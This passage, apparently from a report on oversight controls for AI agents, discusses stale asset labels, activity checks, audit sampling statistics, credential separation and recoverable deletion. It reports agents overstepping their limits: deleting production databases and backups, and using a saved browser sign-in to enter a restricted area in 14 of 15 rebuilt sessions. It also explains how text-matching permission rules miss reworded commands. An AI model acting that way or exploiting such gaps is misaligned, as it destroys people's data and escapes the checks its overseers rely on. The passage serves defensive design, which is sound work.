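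An organisation can also limit the strict default to actions that destroy data or send it elsewhere, and let agents read unlabelled internal files without approval. That would leave some risk of an agent reading a confidential file it should not see.

A bigger danger is that people label assets low-criticality just to stop the requests. A blank label at least shows that nobody has judged the asset, whereas a low label hides this. Requiring a checkable reason for every low label makes it slower to label assets without judging them, and random checks can find people who do so anyway.

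### Checking for live signs of use

Before an agent deletes something, a control can check for evidence that somebody still uses it, such as recent orders, logins, changes to the data, or connections from other systems. This can expose a stale label even if nobody noticed the change. In the ordering example, one query for the date of the latest order would have contradicted the "test" tag.

NIST's guidance allows for such checks. In it, Hu and colleagues distinguish stored attributes from conditions that software detects at the time of a request, such as the time of day or a system's status. Rules based on these conditions can override rules based on stored attributes. For agents, signs of use should override a label only to make a check stricter, and their absence should not cancel a "production" label.

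A check for recent activity has to look back far enough to catch systems that are rarely used. If a payroll system runs once a month, a search of the past seven days will find activity only about a quarter of the time. A 35-day search would find it every time but would usually miss a system that a company uses once a year for its tax return. Backups are even harder to catch, because nobody touches them until something goes wrong. Monitoring software and the agent's own queries can also make an abandoned database look busy, so the check should ignore activity from their accounts.

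The control needs only one or two queries per destructive action, but engineers have to write a suitable query for each type of asset. It also has to recognise that an action is destructive, which is difficult from the command's text alone. Wang and colleagues found that checks matching the text of an action were weaker than other defences, because rephrased attacks still caused some harm. Text matching can also fail without an attacker. According to Claude Code's documentation, a rule that asks the user before any command beginning with "git push" does not match the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push".

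No trial has tested live signs of use separately with agents. The closest evidence is that hazard warnings succeeded in the rebuilt incidents, but this doesn't show how often a query would produce a correct warning.

### Randomly checking low-labelled assets

Every measure described so far can leave some low criticality labels wrong without anyone noticing. To estimate how many, an organisation can pick a random sample of assets labelled low and have someone compare each label with the asset as it is now.

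Suppose staff check 300 such assets and find no error. If the true share of wrong labels is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If 1% or more of the low labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain at least one error at least 95% of the time. The organisation can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A shortcut for any error-free sample is to divide three by its size, so 100 assets give a limit of 3% and 1,000 give 0.3%. If the sample of 300 does contain errors, the limit rises:

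| Errors found in 300 assets | Best estimate of the error rate | True rate is below this, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Wang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to tests of agents. If a model causes no harm in 15 sessions, its true rate of harm could still be about 20%. After 30 harmless sessions, the rate could still be about 11%.

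Oversight depends on the share of critical assets that have low labels, which can be large even when only 1% of low labels are wrong. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 assets and 500 of them have high labels, all correct. If 1% of the other 9,500 are in fact critical, 95 critical assets have low labels, or 16% of all critical assets. With the model's invented catch rates, oversight would miss 23% of harmful actions, compared with 10% if every label were right. To be confident that fewer than 5% of critical assets have low labels, the organisation would need to check roughly 1,000 low labels without finding an error.

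At 20 minutes each, 300 checks take 100 hours, which most large organisations could manage once a year. They can get more from those hours by sampling assets in proportion to how often agents act on them. The sample's error rate then reflects the low-labelled assets that agents work on, and no checks are used on assets that agents never touch, such as a scratch server.

The calculation assumes that the draw is random and the checker is always right. If the checker misses a quarter of the errors, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.3%. The less careful of the two lawyers who reviewed government records missed about that share. A sample drawn from the inventory can't include unlisted assets. To cover them, staff can instead sample network addresses from the weekly discovery search and check whether each has a record.

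### Separate production credentials

An agent can't delete a database that its credentials don't give it access to, even if the database is labelled wrongly. Wang and colleagues therefore advise people who build agents to keep production credentials out of the agent's reach. In their rebuilt version of the Australian Medicare incident, the models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. This advice is drawn from incidents, however, and the two defences that Wang and colleagues report as eliminating harm were user confirmation and tracking where data flows.

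Separate credentials for staging and production would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, in which an agent working on a staging task found a token that also worked in production. They might not have protected the ordering database. It began as a test system, so it is probably still in the company's test account, where the agent's test credentials would reach it even after customers started using it. Separating credentials requires someone to decide which systems count as production, and that decision can go stale like any other label.

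Two additions make the separation less dependent on labels. The company can block outside customers from reaching anything in the test account, so nobody can put a test system into real use without moving it. It can also give agents credentials that do not allow permanent deletion anywhere. Claude Code's "deny" rules are comparable, because users can't override the ones that administrators set. The classifier's rules are a weaker boundary, because a developer's exception can override some of the organisation's blocks.

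Some label-independent controls do slow useful work, as critics object. Engineers lose time when an agent legitimately needs production access and someone else has to grant it. Claude Code lets a company send every shell command to the classifier, including those that narrow rules would have allowed immediately. This catches destructive options hidden in familiar commands, but every command must wait for a decision. Requiring a person to confirm every action would be slower still.

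### Recoverable deletion

Making deletion reversible barely slows agents down. When an agent deletes a database, the system hides it and keeps the contents for, say, 30 days. A company that stores 100 terabytes and deletes 0.2 terabytes a day would need 6 terabytes of extra space. It would also need an exception for personal data that the law requires it to erase sooner.

Backups work the same way for all five label failures, because they don't depend on a label. The evidence is a few incidents. Amazon's hidden copy saved DataTalks.Club's course platform, whereas the agent at PocketOS was able to delete the backups too. The copies therefore have to be stored where the agent's credentials don't let it delete them, and staff should practise restoring them.

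Recovery reduces the harm from missed actions but not the number of actions that oversight misses. In the original example, 26% of harmful actions get through. Suppose, using invented shares, that 60% of the harm comes from deleted or overwritten data and that restoring the data undoes 90% of that harm. The remaining harm would then be 12% of the total, close to the 10% that would remain if every label were right and nothing were recoverable.

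The protection fails if it covers only the deletion of whole databases. In the Prisma incident, the database remained but its contents disappeared, so the company also needs regular snapshots of the contents. Thirty days of protection is too short for data that people open once a year. Switching a system off for a few weeks before deleting it helps only if somebody tries to use it during that time.

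Nobody can recall a file that an agent has sent to an outsider, so an organisation still has to prevent leaks of confidential data by limiting what the agent can read or where it can send files.
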